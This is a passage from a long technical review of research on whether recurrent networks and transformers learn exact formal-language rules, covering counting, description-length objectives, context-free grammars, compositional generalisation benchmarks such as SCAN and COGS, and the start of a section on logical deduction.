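| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
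| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

L1 and L2 strongly favour the network that fails, because exact counting needs large weights to hold the gates at 1. Some of the gap comes from setting those weights to 127. Weights of 20 would bring the gates within a few billionths of 1 and reduce the L1 figure to about 48, but that is still far above the trained network's 16.7. The coefficient of 0.1 is more open to criticism than the choice of 127, because it is so high that the penalty makes up nearly all of that 16.7. A much smaller coefficient would do less harm, but the objective would then be close to plain cross-entropy.

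Plain cross-entropy is almost the same for the two networks. A third network, trained without a regulariser or early stopping, had a slightly lower loss than the hand-built one (0.357) but was less accurate on long strings. Any finite sample contains accidental frequencies, and a network can always lower its loss by fitting them. More data would reduce this gain but would hardly help with long strings. With these probabilities, only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's, so failures on such strings almost never affect the training loss. This is as much a problem with the training data as with the loss, and Suzgun and colleagues found that LSTMs generalised best when all training lengths were equally common.

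The evidence that the correct LSTM is an optimum under minimum description length is weaker than it looks. Lan and colleagues checked a two-dimensional slice of the weight space around it. Almost any small random change turns a whole number such as 127 into a fraction that takes more bits to encode, so a wrong network with whole-number weights could also come out as the lowest point in its neighbourhood. They acknowledge that a network with a lower total description length but worse performance could exist elsewhere. The 2021 search is more convincing because it could have returned a simple wrong network but found the counter.

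Abudy and colleagues started from correct networks and continued to train them. A suitable objective should keep such a network or replace it with one at least as good. With the genetic algorithm, minimum description length kept the 139-bit counter, while L1, L2 and no regulariser all replaced it with larger networks. Gradient descent also moved a correct network for aⁿbⁿ away from its starting weights under all three standard objectives. This worsened its test loss only slightly, from 0.1% above the optimum to between 0.2% and 0.5%. Abudy and colleagues do not report the length at which the network began to miscount.

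### Can gradient descent find the short description?

Minimum description length is hard to optimize. The number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction jumps up and down as the weight changes, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Genetic search is slow, and the networks in these studies have at most a few dozen units. Lan, Abudy and their colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave transformers to future work.

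Transformers also have trouble counting. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that traditional recurrent networks easily count beyond their training range, while whether transformers can depends on their position encoding. Newer recurrent designs mostly do worse than the old ones. The C-RASP theory predicts that transformers can handle such tasks beyond their training range, but it assumes an idealised learner that chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits the data. Zetzsche and colleagues likewise consider a learner that searches only among programs of limited size. Both guarantees therefore assume a preference for simplicity much like the one Lan and colleagues want to add to the loss.

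Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent can follow. It treats each weight as a probability distribution and makes weights cheap to describe if they cluster tightly around a few shared values. They tested it on parity:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on longer strings |
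|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual loss | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The objective clearly favours the general solution, but training from random weights did not come close to it. This may be partly because the shared values collapsed into a single cluster, as they did in a simpler experiment. A differentiable objective therefore answers the objection in principle, but the solution is still hard to find.

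Better starting weights are another possible remedy. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained an LSTM on thousands of formal languages in turn, to give it starting weights that favour simple grammars. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one of these networks, with 1,024 hidden units per layer, on aⁿbⁿ. With 1,000 training strings, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings, but placed the end marker correctly only up to n = 38. With 100,000 strings, the limit was n = 45, although the training strings already went up to n = 37. Longer training on small samples from 56 languages also made the network's predictions on new strings worse. These results fit the case against cross-entropy, but Well and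 colleagues did not train the same network with another objective. Lan and Katzir also co-wrote this paper, so most of the evidence for the argument comes from one group.

The strongest counterexample uses an ordinary squared-error loss. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read, write and move on an unlimited grid. The training data recorded every symbol an expert program read and wrote and every move it made, but not its internal states. A controller trained on 25 such traces of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The researchers converted trained controllers into finite machines and proved that these machines add and multiply correctly at every length. The proof for the neural controllers themselves also needs assumptions that the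 researchers checked by experiment.

Each step in these traces has exactly one correct action, so a correct controller can reach zero loss and has no accidental frequencies to fit. This can't fully explain its success, because Suzgun and colleagues removed the same source of error by training their LSTMs to predict the full set of permitted next symbols, and the networks still failed on long strings. The external memory probably matters more, because a controller that keeps its digits on a grid needs only a fixed number of internal states. An LSTM that counts in its cell has to keep the count exact as it grows, and training on short strings does little to remove a small leak from the cell.

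## Context-free grammars and deep nesting

A single counter is enough for aⁿbⁿ because all the a's are interchangeable. Nested brackets of two kinds need more memory. In both ([]) and ([)], the counts of open round brackets and open square brackets return to zero without falling below it, but only ([]) is balanced. A recogniser has to store the order in which the brackets opened, and a stack does this by keeping the most recent unclosed bracket on top. Theorists call the language of balanced strings with k kinds of bracket Dyck(k).

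### A recursive grammar

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, use a grammar with one kind of bracket that is small enough to follow by hand. It starts with S and has four rules, each with a probability:

- S → (T), 0.7
- S → SS, 0.3
- T → (T), 0.8
- T → a, 0.2

The rule T → (T) is recursive, because T appears in its own replacement, so there is no limit to how deeply brackets can nest. The rule S → SS is recursive too, but it only places blocks side by side. One derivation is

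S → SS → (T)S → (a)S → (a)(T) → (a)((T)) → (a)((a)).

The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and this string reaches depth 2:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | a | ) | ( | ( | a | ) | ) |
| Depth after it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The usual way to check whether a grammar generates a string is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers for reuse. Here each small problem is whether a given grammar symbol can generate a given stretch of the string:

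1. T can generate the a at position 2 and the a at position 6.
2. Both S and T can therefore generate (a), at positions 1–3 and at positions 5–7.
3. Both can also generate ((a)), at positions 4–8, because T can generate what is inside the outer brackets.
4. S can generate the whole string, because it can generate positions 1–3 and positions 4–8, and there is a rule S → SS.

The number of possible trees can grow exponentially with the length of a string, but filling in this table takes time proportional to the cube of the length. Some stored answers are irrelevant. For example, S could generate positions 5–7, but the brackets around them can only enclose a T. The inside–outside algorithm does the same work with probabilities, then makes a second pass from the whole string down to its parts, using the context to rule out such answers.

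The last step combines two neighbouring pieces. A network doing this at position 8 would have to retrieve what it stored about the piece ending at position 3.

### Transformers trained on seven-level grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for this kind of retrieval in transformers with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. They trained the networks from scratch on artificial grammars with seven levels. These grammars replace each symbol with two or three symbols from the level below, so six rounds of replacement can produce a string of up to 3⁶ = 729 symbols. Strings in their hardest grammar have a median length of 247 symbols, and they estimate that the grammar has more than 10⁸⁰ valid strings.

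These strings have nothing like brackets to mark where each piece starts and ends. One of the grammars includes the rules 8 → 331, 8 → 12, 9 → 33 and 9 → 11. The stretch 33112 could be 331 followed by 12, which gives 88. It could also be 33 followed by 11, which gives 99, with the final 2 starting another piece. The right choice may depend on symbols far away.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network on 4.9 billion symbols of freshly generated strings. When given the first 50 symbols of a new string, or no symbols at all, the network usually generated a valid string. The strings were also about as varied as those from the true grammar, so the network was not just reproducing a small memorised set. The encoding of position made a large difference. On the hardest grammar, the network's next-symbol probabilities were about ten times further from the true ones with GPT-2's original encoding, which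 numbers the positions (a KL divergence of 0.00455), than with one based on the distance between symbols (0.00043). Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that the network with GPT-2's original encoding did not learn the two hardest grammars well.

To see how the networks did it, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the grammar symbol above each position at every level of the tree. The training strings contain only symbols from the bottom level, so a network has to infer the rest. The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy on the hardest grammar. Level 6 is just above the string and level 2 is just below the root.

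| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Original GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

At the end of a piece, a probe could usually identify the piece from the activity at that position or the ones next to it. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance, the remaining attention was strongest from the end of one piece to the nearest end of an earlier piece, such as from position 8 to position 3 in the bracket example. They call the two findings together strong evidence that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming.

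The gap between trained and untrained networks is good evidence that trained networks store grammar symbols. The evidence for the retrieval step is weaker, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not alter the attention to see whether the output changed. Their control network with fixed attention also counts against it. That network averages over the same windows of past symbols whatever the string contains, so it cannot select the ends of pieces. Yet the probes worked just as well on it, and it fitted the hardest grammar better than the original GPT-2 did. Its predictions were still 2.6 times further from the true probabilities than those of the network with distance-based positions, so flexible attention helps, but a network can evidently infer most of the tree without it.

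Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, followed the process during training. The grammar had only three levels of rules but allowed 1,872 tree shapes. The network had to predict the last symbol of a string, and the test strings all had a tree shape that occurs in about one in 8,000 training strings. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values Parley had calculated for predictors that use progressively wider context. At each plateau, probes showed that the network had begun to represent another hidden grammar symbol. Early in training, the network used only the last few symbols and its first few layers. By the end, the middle layers held the most abstract symbols and the later layers refined the prediction, much as an outside pass follows an inside pass. The match between calculated and observed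 losses makes this firmer evidence than attention patterns alone.

Schulz and colleagues found that small transformers trained to predict every symbol of a string improved on all parts of the grammar at once, rather than in stages. They note that earlier studies reporting stages scored only the final symbol and used grammars without recursion, but leave reconciling the results to future work.

### Longer strings and deeper strings

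In the seven-level grammars, no symbol can appear inside itself, so every string's structure has the same depth. A network's success on them is therefore little evidence that it can handle nesting deeper than any it saw in training. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) uses grammars with the same restriction and leaves recursive rules to future work.

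Schulz and colleagues tested recursion by training small transformers on the bracket grammar above, then lengthening the context either by adding more copies of (a) side by side or by applying the recursive rule repeatedly. The error in the next-symbol probabilities stayed low as the flat strings grew but rose with depth, reaching about 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200. The error was almost the same whether the nested part followed a flat string, a completed nested string or an ungrammatical one.

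The correct next-symbol probabilities were the same in all of these contexts, so the networks didn't need a stack, or even a count of the open brackets, to pass. They only had to keep outputting the same probabilities as at shallow depth. This makes the failure more striking, but it also means the experiment did not test whether a network can close 200 brackets correctly.

The rarity of deep strings in training can't be the whole explanation. A block reaches depth 10 about 13% of the time, depth 50 about once in 56,000 blocks, and depth 200 about once in 2 × 10¹⁹. But a string of fifty copies of (a) is far less likely than a block of depth 50. A more plausible reason is that every short stretch of that flat string is familiar from training, while a long run of identical brackets is not.

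A theorem by Schulz and colleagues helps to explain why training tolerates the failure. Let R be the average number of times a symbol reappears in its own replacement. If the network makes the same errors on that symbol wherever it occurs, then

total error = error on the non-recursive parts / (1 − R).

For T, R is 0.8, so an average block expands T five times and each error counts five times. As R approaches 1, the total grows without limit. An error that occurs only at great depth isn't multiplied this way, because it is weighted by the tiny probability of reaching that depth. The loss can therefore be very low while the learned rule is wrong, as with the LSTMs that miscounted long strings of a's.

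Schulz and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that even a two-layer transformer could model this grammar correctly to a very great depth with the right weights, and that gradient descent fails to find those weights. Training on part of a grammar before the whole sometimes lowered the final loss of two-layer networks, but this benefit faded in four-layer networks.

Schulz and colleagues also tested arithmetic on GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It solved all five long sums of 50 shallow expressions, but only two of five single expressions nested seven levels deep. This is a very small sample. If the two kinds of problem were equally hard, seven correct answers out of ten would include all five shallow sums about one time in twelve. The deep expressions can also involve harder fractions. In the paper's examples, the answer to the shallow sum has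 a denominator of 1,260, compared with 448,320,600 for the deep expression. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering and may have used a calculator, solved every expression.

### What theory allows

An ordinary transformer can handle nesting of limited depth. One example is the C-RASP program for brackets nested up to four deep. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer for a class of grammars without recursion. For a grammar with d levels of rules, their network has d attention blocks, each of which computes the symbols one level further up the tree. Another 5d + 7 layers then determine what can come next. The number of layers depends on the depth of the grammar, although the strings can be exponentially longer than that depth. A finite automaton for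 the same language could need exponentially many states.

The construction uses one attention head per block for every possible tree shape, which quickly becomes impractical. Three levels of two-way or three-way branching give the 1,872 shapes in Parley's grammar, and six levels can give about 10⁸⁸. Nandakumar and colleagues describe Allen-Zhu and Li's results as near-perfect accuracy and present them as agreeing with their own bounds. But the theorem requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, which is not true of those grammars. A trained network with 12 heads per layer must also be using a method that needs far fewer heads. The theorem shows that limited depth is no barrier in principle, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 learned these grammars.

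When nesting can be arbitrarily deep, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every context-free language, under the same complexity assumption used to show that it cannot track five objects. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that a transformer can recognise all of these languages if it repeats some of its layers and has blank symbols after the input as working space.

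The method splits deep trees in the middle. For ((((a)))), the network can check the inner part ((a)) at the same time as the outer part ((_)), where the gap stands for a T, and then join the two. Working outwards from the a would take one round per pair of brackets. Every tree splits into reasonably balanced parts this way, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the string's length N. This is the same kind of shortcut as merging permutations in pairs.

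The correct split isn't known in advance, so the network has to try all the possibilities in parallel. An outer part is defined by four positions, its two ends and the two ends of the gap inside it, so there are about N⁴ outer parts. Each can be split further in up to about N² ways, which gives about N⁶ combinations in all.

Languages with simpler grammars need less space. A grammar is unambiguous if every string has at most one tree. The bracket grammar above is ambiguous because it can split (a)(a)(a) after the first or the second block, but the same strings also have an unambiguous grammar. A grammar is linear if each rule leaves at most one symbol to rewrite, as in the palindrome grammar. The table shows what is enough in each case. The figures for N = 100 omit constant factors and use base-2 logarithms.

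| Languages | Repetitions | Blank symbols | At N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | log N | N⁶ | 7 repetitions, 1 trillion blanks |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ | 44 repetitions, 1 million blanks |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | 7 repetitions, 10,000 blanks |

A trillion blanks for a string of 100 symbols is impractical. Even a million would take a lot of computation, since attention compares pairs of positions and there would be about a trillion pairs. These amounts are enough, but a cleverer method might need fewer. The proof also covers only what a network can express, not what it would learn in training.

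In experiments by Jerad and colleagues, transformers that repeated layers more often on longer inputs did better than ordinary ones on several context-free languages. They gained the most, 4 to 8 percentage points, on harder languages such as Dyck(2), palindromes and Boolean formulas that evaluate to true. These gains are modest, given that such networks can in principle overcome a theoretical limit of ordinary transformers.

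### When a hierarchical and a linear rule both fit

Even when a network can represent a tree, its training examples may not require one. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. This fits both a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

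Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch on five tasks of this kind, using training examples that fitted both rules. The test examples fitted only the hierarchical rule, so a network that followed the linear rule would score zero. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about transformers, and Ahuja and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. They compared five objectives, each with five random starts. Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on examples like those in training, but only language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word of both sentences, gave consistently high scores on the hierarchical test, averaging about 76% on English question formation. Training the network to predict only the question, or only the verb to be moved, often failed.

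Changing the size of the network did not close the gap on this task. The best alternative, a 12-layer network trained to predict only the question, averaged 60%. Three of its five runs were perfect, so the other two must have scored about zero. Each network had settled on one rule or the other, so the average does not describe any of them.

The rest of the training data may explain the advantage of language modelling. In half of the examples, the output repeats the input sentence, and these include sentences like the one about the walrus that doesn't sing. A network trained only to predict the output can copy them without analysing them, but one that also has to predict the words of the input must choose between "does" and "do" after "sing", which is easier if it identifies "walrus" as the subject.

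The networks that generalised hierarchically still contained the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads and found one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. Both persisted throughout training, even though the complete network behaved more like one of them. A competing rule may therefore remain in the weights even when test scores show that another rule controls the output.

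To explain the preference, they wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for the simplest task, in which a verb must agree with its subject, and compared how probable each grammar was given the data. A grammar is more probable if it is simpler and if it fits the data better, and minimum description length measures much the same trade-off in bits. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically on datasets where the hierarchical grammar was more probable. The result is a correlation on one artificial task, but it suggests that ordinary language modelling can favour the simpler grammar without an explicit penalty on size.

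## Combinations of rules left out of training

The walrus sentences left open which of two rules applied. Another kind of test uses combinations left out of training. It goes back to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", a property known as systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why this seemed to favour symbolic systems. A system that builds the first sentence from a relation and two names can build the second from the same parts. A neural network may represent each sentence as a whole, so it could succeed on one and fail on the other.

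### New verbs, longer commands and new sentences

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left after walk twice" becomes WALK WALK LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration for each division, averaged over five runs.

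| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The rest of the training data contains more information about one held-out command, "turn left", than about the other, "jump". The action LTURN also occurs in the output for "walk left", so the network is trained on it in combination with other actions, whereas JUMP occurs only in the output for "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command.

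This test is arguably unfair, because no training example shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added a few combinations with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should need far fewer examples to apply it to "jump".

Even on "turn left", where it scored high, the network did not apply a consistent rule. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. The network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

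Some of the errors on longer sequences came from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni made the network produce the correct number of actions, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, though it was only 22.8% on sequences of 48 actions.

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) extended this kind of test to the meanings of sentences by training transformers and LSTMs to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "A balloon was drawn by Emma" has three parts: x₁ is a balloon, x₁ is the thing drawn in event x₃, and Emma does the drawing in x₃. Of the 21 kinds of test, 18 are lexical, meaning they put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not appear during training. The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training but subjects in the test.

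Kim and Linzen's networks scored lower on the structural tests than on the lexical ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical tests as filling fixed templates, so success on them is weak evidence that a network has learned how sentences are built. Failure on the structural tests doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned this. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas that strongly affect scores, so some errors may come from the notation rather than the meaning.

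### Practice on many small grammars

In ordinary training, a word's meaning never changes, so a network can do well without separating the word from the rules that combine it with others. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, took away that option. Meta-learning means training on many tasks in order to become better at learning new ones. Their tasks used made-up words for coloured circles. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times", while in the next "fep" might be a colour. Each task worked as follows:

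1. A program generates a random grammar with four words for colours and three for operations, such as repeating a circle or swapping two phrases.
2. The transformer receives 14 example phrases with their meanings, together with a new phrase to interpret.
3. Training adjusts the weights to improve the answer, then moves on to other phrases and other grammars.

The transformer trained on 100,000 such tasks. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test, so it had to work out the meanings from the examples in its input.

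Lake and Baroni reserved one grammar for testing and also gave it to 25 people, whose answers followed the grammar 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks always followed the grammar when it gave its most probable answers. When the researchers instead sampled answers from its probabilities, 82.4% followed the grammar. The match with the human figure is less impressive because they had mixed human-like errors into the training targets at roughly the rate people made them.

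The method also works on parts of SCAN and COGS if training repeatedly swaps the words' meanings. On combinations with "jump", an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the answers wrong, while one trained this way got 0.22% wrong. On the lexical part of COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. However, the error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and the three structural tests in COGS.

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the method trains the network on the same task and the same class of grammars used to test it. Lake and Baroni partly concede this, since they conclude that the method succeeds only when a new task resembles those in training. To see how close the resemblance has to be, Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the version of the network that had been the most systematic, which was trained only on correct answers. They kept the test grammar and its examples but tried 100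 other queries, varying which word stood for which colour. For 51 queries the network was right under every assignment of words to colours, for 24 under some, and for 25 under none.

The network's accuracy depended on which colour it had seen only in isolation, though colour should make no difference to a rule. On one query, it was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

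Goodale and Mascarenhas also varied how many times the repeating word repeats its circle. The network could learn to repeat it two to eight times, less reliably for the higher numbers, but could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. The failure at nine may be another failure to handle longer outputs, since no operation in training produced more than eight circles. The failure at one is harder to explain this way. They also retrained a network without any operations that produce four circles, and it could not reliably learn those operations from examples, even though it had trained on shorter and longer ones.

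Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that current systems manage such tasks only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. Lake and Baroni's network still combines words it has just met, which the ordinary transformer could not do, but only within one family of grammars. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even perfect scores would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could behave systematically and wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic.

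### Two operators that never occur together

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, left out a pairing of two operations on numbers. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so each has six bits. Five of the seven operators (XOR, OR, AND, NOR and NAND) combine two numbers bit by bit. XOR, for example, gives 1 wherever the two bits differ. The other two operators shift a number's bits one place to the left or right. The network receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, and has to find the operators for which

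(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d.

It then applies the second operator to u instead of c. Suppose the input is 12, 5, 3, 11, 20:

1. 12 XOR 5 is 9, because 001100 and 000101 give 001001.
2. 9 OR 3 is 11, because 001001 and 000011 give 001011. This matches d, and no other pair of operators does.
3. The network should therefore write 12 XOR 5 = 9 and 9 OR 20 = 29, and name the operators.

Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained a small transformer on 48 of them, with about 3,000 examples each, and tested it on the one left out. If that pair is XOR followed by OR, the training data still includes XOR followed by every operator except OR, and OR preceded by every operator except XOR. Gray repeated the experiment for every pair and analysed four in detail. The table gives all figures as percentages, and its last column shows the accuracy of networks that had to name the operators without writing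 the intermediate numbers.

| Pair left out | Three runs | Average | Operator names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 70.4, 74.0, 75.2 | 73.2 | 29.1 |
| AND, then left shift | 50.8, 60.2, 54.8 | 55.3 | 14.5 |
| NAND, then OR | 37.0, 47.6, 78.6 | 54.4 | 33.3 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 30.4, 35.0, 19.2 | 28.2 | 6.1 |

Picking one of the 49 pairs at random would be right about 2% of the time. The networks averaged 41.8% over all 49 experiments, well above chance.

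Interpolation, or predicting a new case from its similarity to training examples, does badly on this task. Gray's nearest-neighbour method scored 0% on every pair, but it is a weak baseline because it copies the operator pair of a similar training example and so can never output a pair absent from training. Kernel regression, which weights all the examples by similarity, averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 18.2%.

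Gray also proves that interpolation must fail, but only for a separate experiment on a row of bits. At each step, every bit in the row becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, which is the parity of three bits. This rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits, and Gray left one of them out of training. If the missing entry is 010, the correct output is 1, but the three patterns that differ from it in one bit (110, 000 and 011) all have output 0, so interpolating from them gives the wrong answer.

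The network can still find the right value for the missing entry, because a wrong guess spoils its predictions for later steps, where it does get feedback. Gray counted a run as successful if the network got the missing entry right at least 70% of the time. Only 8 of 80 short runs succeeded, compared with 47 of 60 longer ones. The best networks computed XOR exactly.

The title fits this experiment better than the one on operator pairs, where training included many examples of each operator but none that combined the two. The scores on those pairs are good evidence that the network computed something beyond its examples. In another test, with XOR and OR as the missing pair, Gray replaced some of the input numbers with numbers that fitted a different operator. The network output the new operator in 77 to 100% of cases, depending on the operator, so it had at least partly separated the two.

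Gray's results on missing pairs are poor evidence that the networks learned exact rules. A network with exact rules for all seven operators would score as well on missing pairs as on familiar ones, but Gray's networks did better on familiar pairs, scoring 88 to 94%. Exact rules would also give consistent results between runs, but with NAND and OR left out, accuracy ranged from 37.0 to 78.6% between networks that differed only in their random seed. The training data contained enough information to do better. A program that reconstructed a table for each operator from the training chains, and then tried every pair, scored at least 99% on each of the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists its results.

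Gray attributes the low score for right shift and XOR to lost information. A right shift discards the lowest bit, so 12 and 13 both become 6. The training chains then constrain what the network learns about the operator less, and an approximate version can fit them but fail in a new combination. This explanation is plausible for the four pairs in the table, but AND and OR lose information too, and pairs that contain them did better. Across all 49 pairs, the lowest scores, down to 9.2%, came from pairs of closely related operators such as NAND and NOR, probably because the network has difficulty telling the two apart.

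### Larger networks and more varied examples

Writing the intermediate numbers helped Gray's networks a great deal. Writing intermediate results made an even larger difference in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers to apply two to six functions in a row to a string of letters. In one version of the task, each function replaced every letter according to its own random table. Networks that learned only from the final string scored zero on sequences of functions left out of training, even sequences of just two. Those that learned to write the string after each function were nearly perfect.

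In a second version, the functions were operations such as sorting the letters or finding the most frequent one. Networks trained on final answers now often succeeded, but mostly because different sequences of operations can compute the same thing. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order, so a network that has learned one sequence can already produce the right answers for the other. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did.

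The second figure depends on a very strict definition that counts two sequences as equivalent if they agree on as little as 1% of inputs. With a threshold of 50%, accuracy without equivalents was 28%. The zero on random tables does not have this weakness, because no two sequences there compute the same function.

Networks with 12 layers behaved similarly to those with 3. The variety of the training sequences mattered more than the number of layers. For both kinds of network, accuracy fell as the positions of the functions differed more between training and test. SCAN's "jump" is an extreme case, because it occurs in training only on its own. Pruthi and colleagues also found that networks trained to write every step did well only when the number of functions in the test was close to the number in training.

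Other studies also find that more data is a poor substitute for more varied data. On a benchmark of database questions, *-CFQ* (2020) reports that new combinations stayed difficult at every training size, although more data kept reducing the errors. In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on combinations left out of training. Adding more images alone did not solve this, but adding more kinds of combination helped.

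*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence that scale helps networks handle new combinations. They built tasks by choosing a few components from a larger set, and trained ordinary feedforward networks on some of the possible combinations. With 16 components and up to three per task, the networks' outputs on unseen combinations accounted for 95 to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. Larger networks did better, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Training still had to include every component, and no group of components could occur only with one another.

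Redhardt and colleagues add the components together, so their order doesn't matter and none has to work on another's output, unlike the rules in Pruthi and colleagues' sequences. Their measure also gives credit for answers that are nearly right, while Pruthi and colleagues count a string with one wrong letter as an error. The two results are therefore compatible, because scale can help a network add familiar components together without teaching it to apply one rule to the result of another in a single pass.

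Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied how much evidence a network needs to learn two rules applied in sequence. A random table turns two symbols into a third, and a second table combines the third symbol with another input symbol to give the answer. The network sees only the inputs and the answer. If two pairs keep giving the same answers when combined with the same other symbols, a learner can infer that the pairs are interchangeable and apply what it knows about one to the other.

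With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples gave every new combination at least one such shared context, provided both of its table entries had occurred in training. One was rarely enough in practice, and test accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts. Chang and colleagues proved how fast the number of examples must grow with the number of symbols for a learner that relies on this kind of evidence. The growth rate they measured matched the prediction and stayed the same when they enlarged the transformer from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

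Writing out the hidden symbol reduced the number of examples needed. But when one input symbol fed into both tables, the networks failed to form a single representation of the hidden symbol, and they needed to see nearly all the possible combinations even when the symbol was written out.

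## Deduction in propositional logic

A deduction problem states its rules in the input, and they change from one problem to the next. The network only has to learn the procedure for applying them, which is to repeat modus ponens until it yields the answer or nothing new follows. In the tests on new combinations, networks had to learn the rules from examples.

### Facts, rules and forward chaining

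In the simplest problems, each predicate is an adjective, such as "tame" or "friendly", that is true or false of one person. A fact states that a predicate is true. A rule has one or more premises and a single conclusion, as in "if lonely and hypocritical, then perfect". A query is provable if it is a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable, and otherwise it counts as false.

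Forward chaining starts with a list of the facts. In each round it adds the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all on the list, and it stops when it reaches the query or when a round adds nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, give an example with 66 rules. The three facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull.

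| Round | Added to the list | Rule that leads towards the query |
|---|---|---|
| Start | shiny, tender, lonely | – |
| 1 | tame, homely, hypocritical | If lonely, then tame |
| 2 | friendly, helpless, perfect, proud | If tame, then friendly |
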